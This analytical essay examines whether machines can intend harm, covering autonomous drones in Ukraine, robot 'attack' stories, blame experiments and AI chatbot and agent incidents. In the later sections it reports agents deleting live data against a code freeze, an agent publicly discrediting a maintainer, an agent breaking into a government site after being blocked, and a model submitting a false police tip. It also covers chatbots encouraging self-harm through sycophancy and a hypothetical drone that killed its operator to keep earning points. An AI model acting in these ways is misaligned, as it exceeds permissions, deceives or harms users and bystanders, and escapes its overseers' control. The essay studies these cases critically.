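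The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but they don't show that it chose a target, because a drone could fly to a fixed point without being steered. The code supports the claim that it chose one, but the specialists who read the code work for one side in the war, and the choice of the propane tanks is an inference. Ruberry (2026) states the drone's autonomy as fact in the headline *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian report on the same investigation, more cautiously presents it as what Ukraine believes.

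Ukrainian developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who runs the drone company Aero Center, told New Scientist that autonomous drones had killed soldiers in an earlier test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, roughly two years before the interview. According to 24tv.ua's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, ten quadcopters flew to a set area and searched for targets, with no video link and no way to call them back. Operators later sent ordinary drones to inspect the area and found, by his account, a couple of soldiers and one truck. Nobody has published a recording of the attack, and in a battle zone something else could have killed the soldiers before the inspection. The claim is plausible but unconfirmed, and it comes from someone who sells drones.

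Ukraine has also tested fully autonomous drones against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back* reports that a former defence minister said the tests killed no civilians.

Whether there has been a confirmed killing by a weapon that selected its own target therefore depends on how one defines "confirmed" and "selected". The Zaporizhzhia deaths are certain and the drone was very likely autonomous, but no independent inquiry has established its autonomy. The drone also missed its target, so it probably hadn't selected the people it killed. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 is correct, then in 2003 a weapon killed someone whom no human had selected, though neither the missile nor the battery's computer used modern AI. No public evidence confirms that an AI-guided weapon has selected a particular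 person and killed them without a human's approval.

### Choosing a target and intending a death

After the Zaporizhzhia attack, the colonel who commands the city's air defences said, "Machines are making decisions to strike." That fairly describes what the drone's software did, but such a decision can be very simple. Developers train this kind of software on thousands of labelled pictures until it can recognise broad categories, such as fuel tanks or military trucks. In flight, it compares the camera image with those categories and steers towards a match.

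Ward and colleagues' test asks whether an agent would still have reason to act if an outcome were already certain. It helps to separate what the drone did from intending a death. If the three people in Zaporizhzhia had been bound to die that evening anyway, the drone would have flown the same course, because nothing in its task depended on them. Their deaths were not its goal or a means to its goal. At most, it was aiming to hit something that looked like a propane tank.

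A drone trained to recognise people would come closer to intending a death, since it would steer at a person because they were a person. But it might dive just as readily at a mannequin, and it would blow itself up without learning whether anyone had died. In Dennett's undemanding sense, such a drone could reasonably be said to be trying to hit people. Evidence that it was trying to kill them would have to show it responding to whether they were dead, for instance by returning to attack a survivor. If it attacked someone because they were in its way, as in a widely repeated story about a simulated drone that killed its operator, that would be evidence of harm as a means to another goal.

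The people who launch these weapons have much clearer intentions. Kokhanovskyi said that his team simply launched the drones and knew that everything the drones found in the area would be destroyed. If soldiers did die, the team had intended to kill soldiers without knowing which ones, much as an artillery crew does when it shells a trench. The instruction amounts to "if you find something of this kind, destroy it", and the drone only determines whether and where that condition is met. Under the Model Penal Code, a conditional purpose of this kind still counts as a purpose.

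The intention of whoever launched the Zaporizhzhia drone is less certain. They presumably wanted to destroy something at the petrol station. The evidence doesn't show whether they also wanted to kill civilians, which would make the killing purposeful under the Code, or were practically certain that civilians would die, which would make it knowing. Even if neither was true, the launch appears at least reckless, because they sent explosives into a city with no means of calling them back, and anyone doing that would normally be aware of the risk to bystanders.

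However, a weapon can do things its commander did not intend. Suppose a commander releases a drone to destroy military trucks, and it mistakes a school bus for one and hits it. The commander intended to attack trucks, and the drone had no concept of schoolchildren, so nobody intended to attack the bus, just as nobody intended to kill the Tornado's crew.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that cases like the school bus make autonomous weapons unethical. He starts from the principle that war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes, then considers three candidates for that responsibility.

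The programmers may have warned the military that the weapon could make mistakes. If it is truly autonomous, they also can't predict or control its choices, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander sent the weapon into battle but did not choose the target, and blaming the commander seems less fair the more independently the weapon acts. The machine made the choice, but it can't suffer, so Sparrow thinks punishing it would be meaningless. He concludes that nobody is responsible and that armies therefore shouldn't use such weapons.

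A commander can be responsible for releasing a weapon even if the commander didn't choose its target. If you let a dangerous dog loose in a playground, you can't excuse yourself by saying that the dog decided whom to bite. A commander can also be reckless or negligent without intending to hit the wrong target. One who knows that a drone sometimes mistakes buses for trucks, and releases it near a school anyway, has been reckless. One who never asked how often it makes mistakes may have been negligent.

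Sparrow could answer that this reply only works when the error was foreseeable. If the designers tested the weapon thoroughly, the commander used it carefully, and it still did something nobody could have expected, no one has been reckless or negligent. That seems correct, but the same is true when a well-maintained aircraft crashes because of an unknown defect, and people don't usually conclude that flying is unethical. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that the crucial issue is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly among the people it endangers, and that governments have a duty to regulate how companies design and build it.

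The Patriot cases give some support to both sides. Nobody was punished for the three deaths, which is close to the outcome Sparrow feared. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, from the computer's criteria to the routing of aircraft, and Central Command found no negligence by the crew. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order before the F/A-18 was hit, but Central Command later announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

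But the errors were foreseeable. Tests before the war had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, and Hawley had warned the Army in a 1992 paper about relying on automatic mode. He writes that one of the Army's investigators later told him the paper had predicted everything that went wrong. People with the authority to change the training, the software or the rules for firing could have acted on those warnings. In this case, there were people to hold responsible, but the institutions involved failed to do so.

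## Reported robot attacks and why people see intent in them

The best-known stories of robots deliberately attacking people have much less evidence than the accidents that investigators reconstructed. Most of these stories rest on a short video, a news report or a conference talk. As far as anyone can tell, the Tesla, chess and Unitree robots did hurt or frighten people, but people added the hostile motive when they retold the stories. The stories of a drone that killed its operator and of robots that shot 29 scientists included a deliberate attack from the beginning, but there is no evidence that either event happened.

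### Accidents retold as attacks

The Tesla story comes from *At Tesla's Giant Texas Factory, Injuries and Safety Lapses Mount*, an investigation by the technology news site The Information. In 2021 an engineer was programming robots at Tesla's factory in Austin. His team had disabled two robots that cut car parts out of cast aluminium, but had accidentally left on a third, which picked up and moved the parts. Two witnesses said that this robot pinned him against a surface as it made its normal motions, and that its claws drew blood from his back and arm. A colleague hit the emergency stop. The engineer then worked himself free and fell a couple of feet down a chute for scrap metal.

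The story spread in late 2023 under headlines such as the Daily Mail's *Tesla robot ATTACKS an engineer at company's Texas factory during violent malfunction* (2023). The newspaper also found an entry in Tesla's injury log for 10 November 2021, which lists a robot as the cause of a cut to an engineer's left hand and records no days off work. This is probably the same accident, because Tesla reported no other robot injury at the plant in 2021 or 2022, but the witnesses' account of where he was hurt differs from the log. The log may also understate the injury, since a lawyer for workers at the factory told the newspaper that Tesla's reports left out some injuries and a death.

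In *A Tesla factory robot reportedly attacked a worker and left them bleeding*, Ivanova (2023) wrote that the robot had broken the first of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the science-fiction rule that a robot must not hurt a human. To follow that rule, a robot would need to detect humans, and nothing in the witnesses' account suggests that this one could. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *Tesla Factory Robot Attacks Engineer, Causing Serious Injury* adds that the robot malfunctioned and that Tesla reportedly concealed the event for two years. But the robot was going through its normal motions and, like the die-casting robot of 1984, was working as designed in a dangerous setting. Tesla had also reported an injury to the county. It is unclear why nobody had switched the robot off.

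At the Moscow Chess Open in July 2022, a chess robot broke the finger of its seven-year-old opponent. The Washington Times (2022) describes a video in which the robot's arm removes a piece and the boy quickly moves one of his own onto the same square. The arm then reaches for the new piece but closes on his finger. Adults needed about 15 seconds to free him, and the BBC's *Chess robot breaks seven-year-old boy's finger during Moscow Open* reports that he played the final days of the tournament in a cast.

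Sergey Lazarev, the president of the Moscow Chess Federation, said that the boy had not given the robot enough time and that its operators had apparently "overlooked some flaws" (Angelova and McCluskey, 2022, *Chess-playing robot breaks boy's finger at Moscow tournament*). Both could be true, but the federation had rented the robot and so had some reason to emphasise the boy's haste. If a gripper cannot distinguish a finger from a chess piece, it will close on whichever is on the square. *Russian Chess Robot Breaks Its Seven-Year-Old Opponent's Finger During A Match* (All That's Interesting, 2022) says the robot "became flustered" and reached across the board to break the finger. The video shows only an arm returning to the square it had just been working on. It is still unclear what the robot's sensors registered and why it gripped hard enough to break a bone.

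In 2025 several videos showed humanoid robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, mostly the H1, which is 180 cm tall and weighs 47 kg. In the first, from a festival in Tianjin in February, an H1 in a colourful jacket moves suddenly towards people behind a barrier. The OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* describes this as an attack on someone who had held out a hand to shake, but says nobody reported an injury. New Atlas, in *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?*, could not verify the clip. The organisers reportedly called the event a simple failure, which doesn't explain what failed. A stumble could explain the movement, since a two-legged robot that tips forward has to step forward to stay upright.

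A second video, from May, shows an H1 hanging from a small crane with two men beside it. The robot begins swinging its arms and legs wildly and knocks over equipment. The Western Journal's *Humanoid Robot Attacks Humans After Terrifying Error* compared this to a tantrum and said the robot seemed at times to direct its violence at one of the men. Boing Boing (2025) reports that a worker pulled the crane back and that the robot stopped once it was hanging in the air, but the OECD's AI-written entry, *Unitree H1 Malfunction*, says it stopped only after a complete power shutdown.

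Nobody has established the cause. New Atlas reported a YouTube channel's suggestion that the tether attached to the robot's head had upset its balance system, making it correct violently as though it were falling. Unitree had not replied to the site's questions. Ngo (2025), in *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?*, mentions preliminary reports of a coding error.

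A similar video from July has a better explanation, which came from one of the people running the robot. Cix Liv of REK, a robot-combat company, wrote that his team had run "a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground", according to Dynamic Business. A full-body policy is a program that turns sensor readings into commands for all the joints at once. The robot balances by pushing against the floor, so if its feet are in the air, a correction that should steady the body makes it swing instead. The program then corrects again, and the movements can grow until something breaks. If he is right, the robot would have thrashed just as wildly in an empty room and was not aiming at the technicians. Nobody had independently verified the clip when Ngo (2025) wrote about it in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*. Liv's explanation doesn't fit the May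 video neatly, because lifting that robot off the ground apparently stopped it.

In December 2025 a smaller Unitree robot, the G1, kicked a man who was controlling it by having it copy his movements. Some of the Chinese-language headlines collected in the OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* called this a rebellion. One report blamed a technical delay, so the robot was apparently copying a kick the man had already made.

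### The drone and the 29 scientists

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a rogue drone at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. Robinson and Bridgewater's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* quotes him at length. In his account, the drone's task was to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, and it got points for each one. A human operator sometimes told it not to attack, which kept it from earning points, so it killed the operator. When its trainers began deducting points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to stop it.

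Hamilton said "We were training it in simulation", so even in his account nobody had died. Early reports such as Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* presented the simulation as one that had taken place. On 2 June the Society added a correction, quoted in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators*, which said that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the story was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. According to a copy of the correction in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* (2023), the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated". An Air Force spokesperson also denied that there had been a simulation.

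No evidence of a simulation has emerged, although the Air Force had an obvious interest in denying the story, and it is odd to describe a thought experiment as training that "we" had done. Gizmodo quotes Hamilton himself as saying "We've never run that experiment". He added that they wouldn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

If the story were true, the drone would have killed the operator as a means to an end, since it switched to cutting the communication link once killing the operator lost it points. But whoever invented the story also invented the drone's behaviour, so the story is not evidence of what a real system would do. Killing the operator would also help the drone only if it were allowed to fire unless told not to. If it needed the operator's approval for each strike, it could earn no more points once the operator was dead.

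The story of the 29 scientists has even less support. Linda Moulton Howe, who writes about UFOs, told it at an event in Los Angeles on 10 February 2018, according to Know Your Meme's *Linda Moulton Howe's Robot Uprising Conspiracy Theory*. PolitiFact quotes her as saying that four robots "being developed for military applications" had killed 29 people with "metal bullets" at a leading Japanese robotics company. According to Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2022), she said her source was a former Marine with links to US intelligence, who told her about it in August 2017. Mimikama, an Austrian fact-checking site, describes a version in which staff had partly dismantled one of the robots, but it connected to a satellite, downloaded assembly instructions and rebuilt itself.

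The details changed as the story spread. Snopes found a version set in South Korea, and Lead Stories found websites that had moved the date to January 2021. By 2023 people were sharing Howe's talk with footage of a robot turning on humans, which PolitiFact traced to computer-generated parodies by the video studio Corridor. Reuters' *No evidence that four AI robots killed 29 scientists* (2023) found nothing to support either the Japanese or the South Korean version.

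Kenji Urada's death at Kawasaki in 1981 led to an official inquiry and press reports, and twenty-nine deaths in one laboratory would be far harder to hide than one. But Truth or Fiction quotes Howe's supposed source as telling her, "you won't hear about it in the news", so anyone who believes the source can treat the lack of news coverage as confirmation.

### Experiments on blaming robots

People retell accidents as attacks partly because they explain robots' behaviour in much the same way as human behaviour. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) reviews several studies of this. Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle presented participants with a robot or a human whose behaviour was equally surprising, intentional and desirable. Participants explained both in terms of beliefs and desires, though they attributed needs and wants to the robot less often. In another study, 20 people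 in a brain scanner interacted with a computer, a robot that did not look human, a human-looking robot or a person. Brain areas that people use to think about other minds were more active when the partner was more human-like. This might help explain why so many viewers saw anger in the H1's flailing, but the sample was small, and in the Tesla story people accused a robot without a humanoid body of an attack.

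People can describe a robot as acting intentionally without believing it has a mind. The researcher Jaime Banks found that people attributed mental states equally to robots and humans when both behaved the same way and gave the same social cues. Yet when she asked directly whether a particular robot had a mind, about 60 per cent said no.

To test whether people attribute a guilty mind to robots, Stuart and Kneer gave 513 people in the US a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with artificial intelligence. In some versions, dry weather made the pollution severe and many people fell ill, while in others heavy rain diluted it and nobody was harmed. Participants rated how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved,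 and what Jarvis knew and wanted.

The ratings were similar for all three kinds of Jarvis. Stuart and Kneer suspected that people might mean such descriptions only metaphorically, so they let participants choose between saying that the robot knew about the pollution and that it "knew", in quotation marks. Participants mostly chose the literal wording. They blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, which Stuart and Kneer think may reflect a worry about excusing the humans responsible.

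An early draft of the paper, with the same number of participants, reports that the experiment also varied whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. Only this factor substantially affected how wrong people thought the action was. The wording of the story probably mattered too. It described the robot as one "who can take his own decisions" and, in half of the versions, stated that "Jarvis knows this", so participants who agreed that the robot knew were partly repeating what they had read.

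Kneer and Stuart recognised that such descriptions might be influencing people, and tested this in a second experiment with 347 participants. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Jarvis is always a robot and always uses the fertiliser, despite being aware of a 20 per cent risk of pollution. The simplest version of Jarvis has concepts such as "potato" and "yield" but not "pollution" or "human health". The middle version has all of these concepts, can hold a conversation, and forms hypotheses about what people are thinking (theory of mind). The most advanced version also has something like emotions, so that a low battery, for example, corresponds to distress.

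People rated the simplest robot as much less reckless and less blameworthy than the other two. Adding emotions to the middle version made no significant difference. Participants judged all three robots' actions about equally wrong, which is strange if the simplest robot didn't know what it was risking. Kneer and Stuart conclude that theory of mind makes people start to blame a robot. But the middle version had several abilities that the simplest one lacked, and the simplest robot's lack of concepts could explain the result by itself. A robot with no concept of human health can hardly know that it is endangering someone's health.

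They also conclude that people shift blame from the company to the robot as the robot becomes more sophisticated, but the evidence for this is weaker. Participants rated the company as less reckless, and its decision as less wrong, when it used one of the more capable robots. The drop in blame narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). Even a clear drop might not have meant that blame shifted to the robot, because a company is more careless when it puts a machine that cannot represent human health in charge of a chemical.

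### Side effects and the word "intentionally"

In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people's use of "intentionally" also depends on whether the result is good or bad. He asked 78 people in a New York park about a company chairman who approves a new programme. In one version, the chairman knows the programme will harm the environment but says he cares only about making a profit, and 82 per cent of the people who read it said he harmed the environment intentionally. The others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23 per cent of them said he helped the environment intentionally.

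This difference is called the Knobe effect. The chairman's attitude is the same in both stories, and the environmental result is a side effect in both. Under the Model Penal Code, he would have caused the harm knowingly but not purposely. Philosophers disagree about whether the ordinary concept of intention includes a moral judgement or the wish to blame someone distorts people's answers. Either way, many people would probably say that the hospital delivery robot injured the man in the corridor intentionally, although by Ward and colleagues' test his injury was only a side effect. Someone who calls a robot's action intentional may therefore mean only that it did something bad and that its program took no account of the harm.

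These results don't help determine what a real robot was aiming at. Jarvis is fictional, and the researchers decided what it knew. Stuart and Kneer say in their draft that people's willingness to blame a machine doesn't settle whether it deserves blame. Even on Dennett's view, which requires only that attributing goals to a machine predicts its behaviour well, investigators would have to test those predictions on the machine. A viewer who thinks the H1 was trying to hit the technician should expect it to follow him if he moves and to stay still if he leaves. Surveys of viewers can't show whether it would do either.

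## Chatbots and software agents outside security tests

Chatbots and software agents leave thousands of words behind, often in the first person, and some write apologies. This text makes their behaviour easier to reconstruct than that of a robot on video, which shows little more than how the robot moved. It also makes it easier to imagine a person behind the words. In security tests, people tell systems to attack something, but as far as anyone knows, nobody had told any of the systems below to do so.

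### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app in which users chat with invented characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*.

In messages that The New York Times published that month, the character pleaded with Setzer not to hurt himself when he wrote about suicide. But in their last exchange, he wrote that he might come home to her, and the character urged him to. Anyone who knew what he meant would have been alarmed, but within the role play, a lover was asking an absent partner to return. The published messages don't show whether the model connected this exchange with the earlier one.

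Garcia's case was about the people who designed and sold the app. According to LegalReader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026), she said the company had built the chatbot mainly for sexual role play but let it present itself as a friend, a romantic partner and even a psychotherapist. Her lawyers argued that the app had few if any ways to protect a child or alert an adult. Some experts told Fortune (2026) that chatbots' human-like manner, long conversations and memory of personal details encourage users to form emotional bonds with them.

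In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In January 2026, before any jury had heard the evidence, Garcia agreed to settle with the company, its two founders and Google. The court dismissed the lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants also settled four other cases.

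### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Most of what the public knows about his conversations with ChatGPT comes from excerpts in their complaint, Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), because the full logs are under seal.

The excerpts show that GPT-4o, the model behind his version of ChatGPT, first helped him with homework and later discussed his despair for hours at a time. It sometimes pointed him to crisis services, and once suggested he get medical attention. But it also answered his questions about methods, told him he did not owe his parents his survival, and offered to help him write them a letter. When he wrote that he wanted to leave something out in his room so someone would find it and stop him, it asked him not to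 leave it out.

According to the family's complaint, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with over 90 per cent confidence, yet gave the last photograph Adam sent a risk score of zero. These scores came from a separate program, so they are evidence of what OpenAI could have known, not of what GPT-4o was trying to do. The complaint also lists 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT and 213 by Adam. These counts don't separate encouragement from warnings, and chatbots' replies are usually longer than users' messages, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems.

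#### What the family alleges

The complaint names as defendants three OpenAI companies, chief executive Sam Altman, and employees and investors whom the family could not yet identify. Its seven counts include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, and none depends on ChatGPT having intended anything. The family writes that ChatGPT "actively worked to displace" Adam's ties to other people, but they attribute this to OpenAI's design choices, such as a memory for personal details and a tendency to flatter, and say that the product was "functioning exactly as designed".

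In October 2025 the family amended the complaint. *News Alert* (2025), a summary from the plaintiffs' side, says that OpenAI twice removed suicide-prevention safeguards to increase engagement, and that this changes the legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. Ostrovsky (2025) reports that the change could raise the damages. The alleged intention is still human, and it concerns the safeguards. In the Model Penal Code's terms, someone who deliberately weakened a safeguard to keep users talking would have acted purposely towards the safeguard, but perhaps only recklessly towards a user's death.

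#### What OpenAI answers

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company blames his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product, and says its terms of service prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. OpenAI also says that the complaint quotes the logs selectively. According to the company, Adam told ChatGPT that he had reached out to people around him and they had ignored him, and that he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11. The complaint also quotes him as saying that he had had these thoughts since he was 11.

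The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". This seems a good answer to the argument about the terms of service, because a rule against asking for advice about self-harm is a sign that the company expected some users to ask for it. His reply does not answer the argument about causation, which a court can assess only with the full logs and evidence about the rest of Adam's life.

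#### Was the model trying to hurt him?

Sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, explains most of the excerpts better than an aim to cause death does. Developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people often rate agreement highly. The complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". The family alleges that ChatGPT validated whatever Adam expressed, but a system trying to cause his death would also have had to push him towards it when he was hopeful.

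Tuovinen also found chatbots that endorsed violence against other people. One suggested that a teenage boy kill his parents, and another encouraged a man who later tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. Chatbots that go along with plans against such different targets are probably following the user's lead.

The exchange about leaving something out in his room fits this explanation less well, because Adam had just said he wanted someone to stop him, and the reply went against that wish. The family argues that the design favoured keeping him in the conversation. The complaint omits some words from the middle of the reply, so the full log might change how it reads.

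Investigators could test these explanations by changing the conversation and generating GPT-4o's reply many times. For example, they could edit one of Adam's messages so that he mentions a plan to talk to his brother. If GPT-4o supported the plan, a tendency to agree with users would be a good explanation of its behaviour. If it regularly steered him away from his brother, that would suggest it had learned to keep users relying on it instead of other people. If it steered him back towards suicide, a harmful aim would become much more plausible. No such test appears to be public.

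Even if GPT-4o had no such aim, it is hard to call the danger unforeseen. Its replies referred to Adam's plans, so information about them was in the text it was working from. A human adviser who wrote those replies would have been at least reckless, but it is unclear whether a model can consciously disregard a risk.

#### The litigation in late 2026

The Raine case has not reached trial. In February 2026 a judge ordered it to proceed together with 11 similar cases and paused them all until another judge took over, according to the order in San Francisco County Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits by July and that lawyers expected 50 or more. On 14 October, eight state attorneys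 general filed their own suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the claims resemble social media claims that Meta had recently settled.

Some of the newer suits use the language of criminal law. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three that allege manslaughter and "deliberate aid and encouragement of suicide", alongside negligence and product liability. ChatGPT isn't a legal person, so the plaintiffs will have to show that OpenAI or its staff acted deliberately. One suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old. It alleges that ChatGPT led him, "unprompted", into conversations that convinced him that life was suffering. If the logs confirm that ChatGPT did this unprompted, sycophancy would be a poor explanation of how those conversations began.

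Other plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for violence against third parties. In one suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, a victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT "failed to connect the dots" in its conversations with the accused gunman, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. This is close to the opposite of alleging intent, since a system that didn't recognise a threat can't have intentionally helped carry it out. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that chatbots aren't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT isn't a product at all. If judges accept the second argument, claims of defective design could fail regardless of what the chat logs contain.

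### Deleted data and apologies

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company whose tools write and run code from plain-English requests. According to Lemkin, who posted screenshots online, he had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent then ran a command that wiped the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. When he asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had seen empty results from the database, "panicked" and made a catastrophic error. It also wrote that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

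Mynavi News (2025) describes a similar case from that November, based on a chat log and video that a developer posted on Reddit. The developer was using Antigravity, Google's programming tool with a built-in agent, and asked the agent to clear a cache (a store of temporary files) so they could restart a server. The agent deleted everything on the drive that contained the cache. When the developer asked whether it had had permission to do this, the agent replied that it absolutely had not, that it had targeted the top level of the drive by mistake, and that it was very sorry.

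Neither apology is good evidence of remorse, or of what the agent wanted when it acted. By the time the developer complained, the model was continuing a text that contained the request, the deletion and a leading question. Training on people's ratings also favours a contrite reply over a defiant one. A different model, given the same log and told that the log was its own, would probably make much the same apology for something it had never done.

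The Replit agent's statement that it "panicked" is no more reliable. People often use the word to explain their own mistakes, so a model trained on their writing is likely to use it too. The agent was also wrong about whether Lemkin could restore the data, so there is little reason to trust its account of its state of mind, which he had no way to check.

An agent's apology can still contain something to investigate. For example, anyone with a record of the Antigravity agent's commands can check its claim that it had the wrong location. Loris Degioanni, the founder of the security company Sysdig, similarly argued in Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it* that oversight must rely on records that an agent can't modify, not on "what it self-reports".

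Mynavi News also dismisses the apology, and focuses more on the fact that the agent judged its permissions correctly only after the damage. It suggests that AI may not understand unspoken rules, such as not deleting unrelated files. But if the agent simply had the wrong location, it may have understood the rule and believed it was following it.

Lemkin, by contrast, had stated the rule explicitly. His agent may have lost track of the freeze during a long conversation, treated the command as a repair that the freeze didn't cover, or broken the rule knowingly. Even a knowing breach would not show that it meant to destroy the data. Someone who ignores a "do not touch" sign to fix a machine may not expect to break it.

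### An attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used free library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project wanted a human to be responsible for each contribution. The agent looked into his past work and published a blog post that named him, accused him of prejudice against AI and attributed his decision to insecurity. It later published an apology, which is no better as evidence than the other two.

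The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people leave an agent working with very little supervision. Its operator eventually contacted Shambaugh anonymously and denied telling the agent to attack him or reading the post before it went up. The operator said that when the agent reported a comment on its work, they usually told it to respond by itself. The operator also shared the file of standing instructions that gave the agent its personality. The instructions included having strong opinions and not backing down. OpenClaw lets an agent edit this file, so a person may not have written every line.

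All this depends on the word of an anonymous person with an obvious reason to deny responsibility, so a human may have asked for the post. But the denial is plausible, because an agent with those instructions, a rejected contribution and a blog would not have needed much more to write it. The internet is full of angry posts by people whose work was rejected, and a language model can easily write a similar one.

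Unlike the deletions, which were not directed at anyone, the post was meant to discredit Shambaugh, whoever was behind it. The reason for discrediting him is less clear. The agent may have been trying to pressure him into accepting the change, or to retaliate. An investigator could replay the episode and have Shambaugh accept the change just before the agent published. If the agent then dropped the post, it had probably been trying to pressure him. If it published anyway, retaliation would be more likely, though it may just have been finishing a post it had started.

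### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website with figures on health spending and drug subsidies. Live Science reports that the agent's task was to research public healthcare spending and that it broke in after being blocked. It also accessed three other government systems. The website held only aggregate figures, and the government said the agent had not accessed any personal information.

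Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". That describes its persistence well, but the agent may not have recognised the block as a refusal. A website can turn a visitor away because the visitor has no right to enter, or because a link is broken or the server is busy. The agent would have been knowingly trespassing only if it understood the block as a refusal, rather than as a technical fault to get around. An outsider would need the agent's transcript to tell which happened.

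Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "our models took actions we did not intend". This describes the company's intentions, and the agent could still have had a clear plan to get in.

However the agent understood the block, it probably broke in only to get the figures, since it would have had no reason to do so if it had already had them. The task did not require damaging the website or harming a patient, and there is no report of either. The Australian government did have to deal with an intrusion, and it criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to report it, a delay that people caused by decision or oversight.

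### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it might have information about a case, and falsely claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Anthropic was running an automated process in which the model made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carried them out.

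Accounts of the model's instructions differ. UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip*, citing the technology site Ars Technica, reports that Anthropic had told the model to fill in forms but not submit them, and that in several cases it submitted them because it expected another confirmation page. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's own report, which says the model was never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The quotation is better evidence, and UA.News may have mixed up two incidents, since Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) mentions a separate case of a model submitting forms to a government website when it should have stopped.

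Anthropic attributes most of the incidents in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction because it can't complete its task. That fits what OpenAI's agent did in Australia but not the false tip, where nothing was blocking the model and the form accepted what it wrote.

The details suggest that the model made up a witness statement only to fill in the form, not to deceive the police. In the tip, the model asked the police to get in touch, but UA.News reports that it left the name and contact fields blank. It also gave no description beyond what was on the page. Someone who wanted to send detectives after the wrong person would have given them a lead. The example task was complete once the form was submitted, whether or not anyone believed the statement.

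The tip could still have done harm if an investigator had taken it seriously, and a careful person would have realised this before submitting it. It was marked as spam and never reached the homicide investigators. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police department called the delay unacceptable and said it had found no sign of unauthorised access to its systems.

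### Was harm part of the plan?

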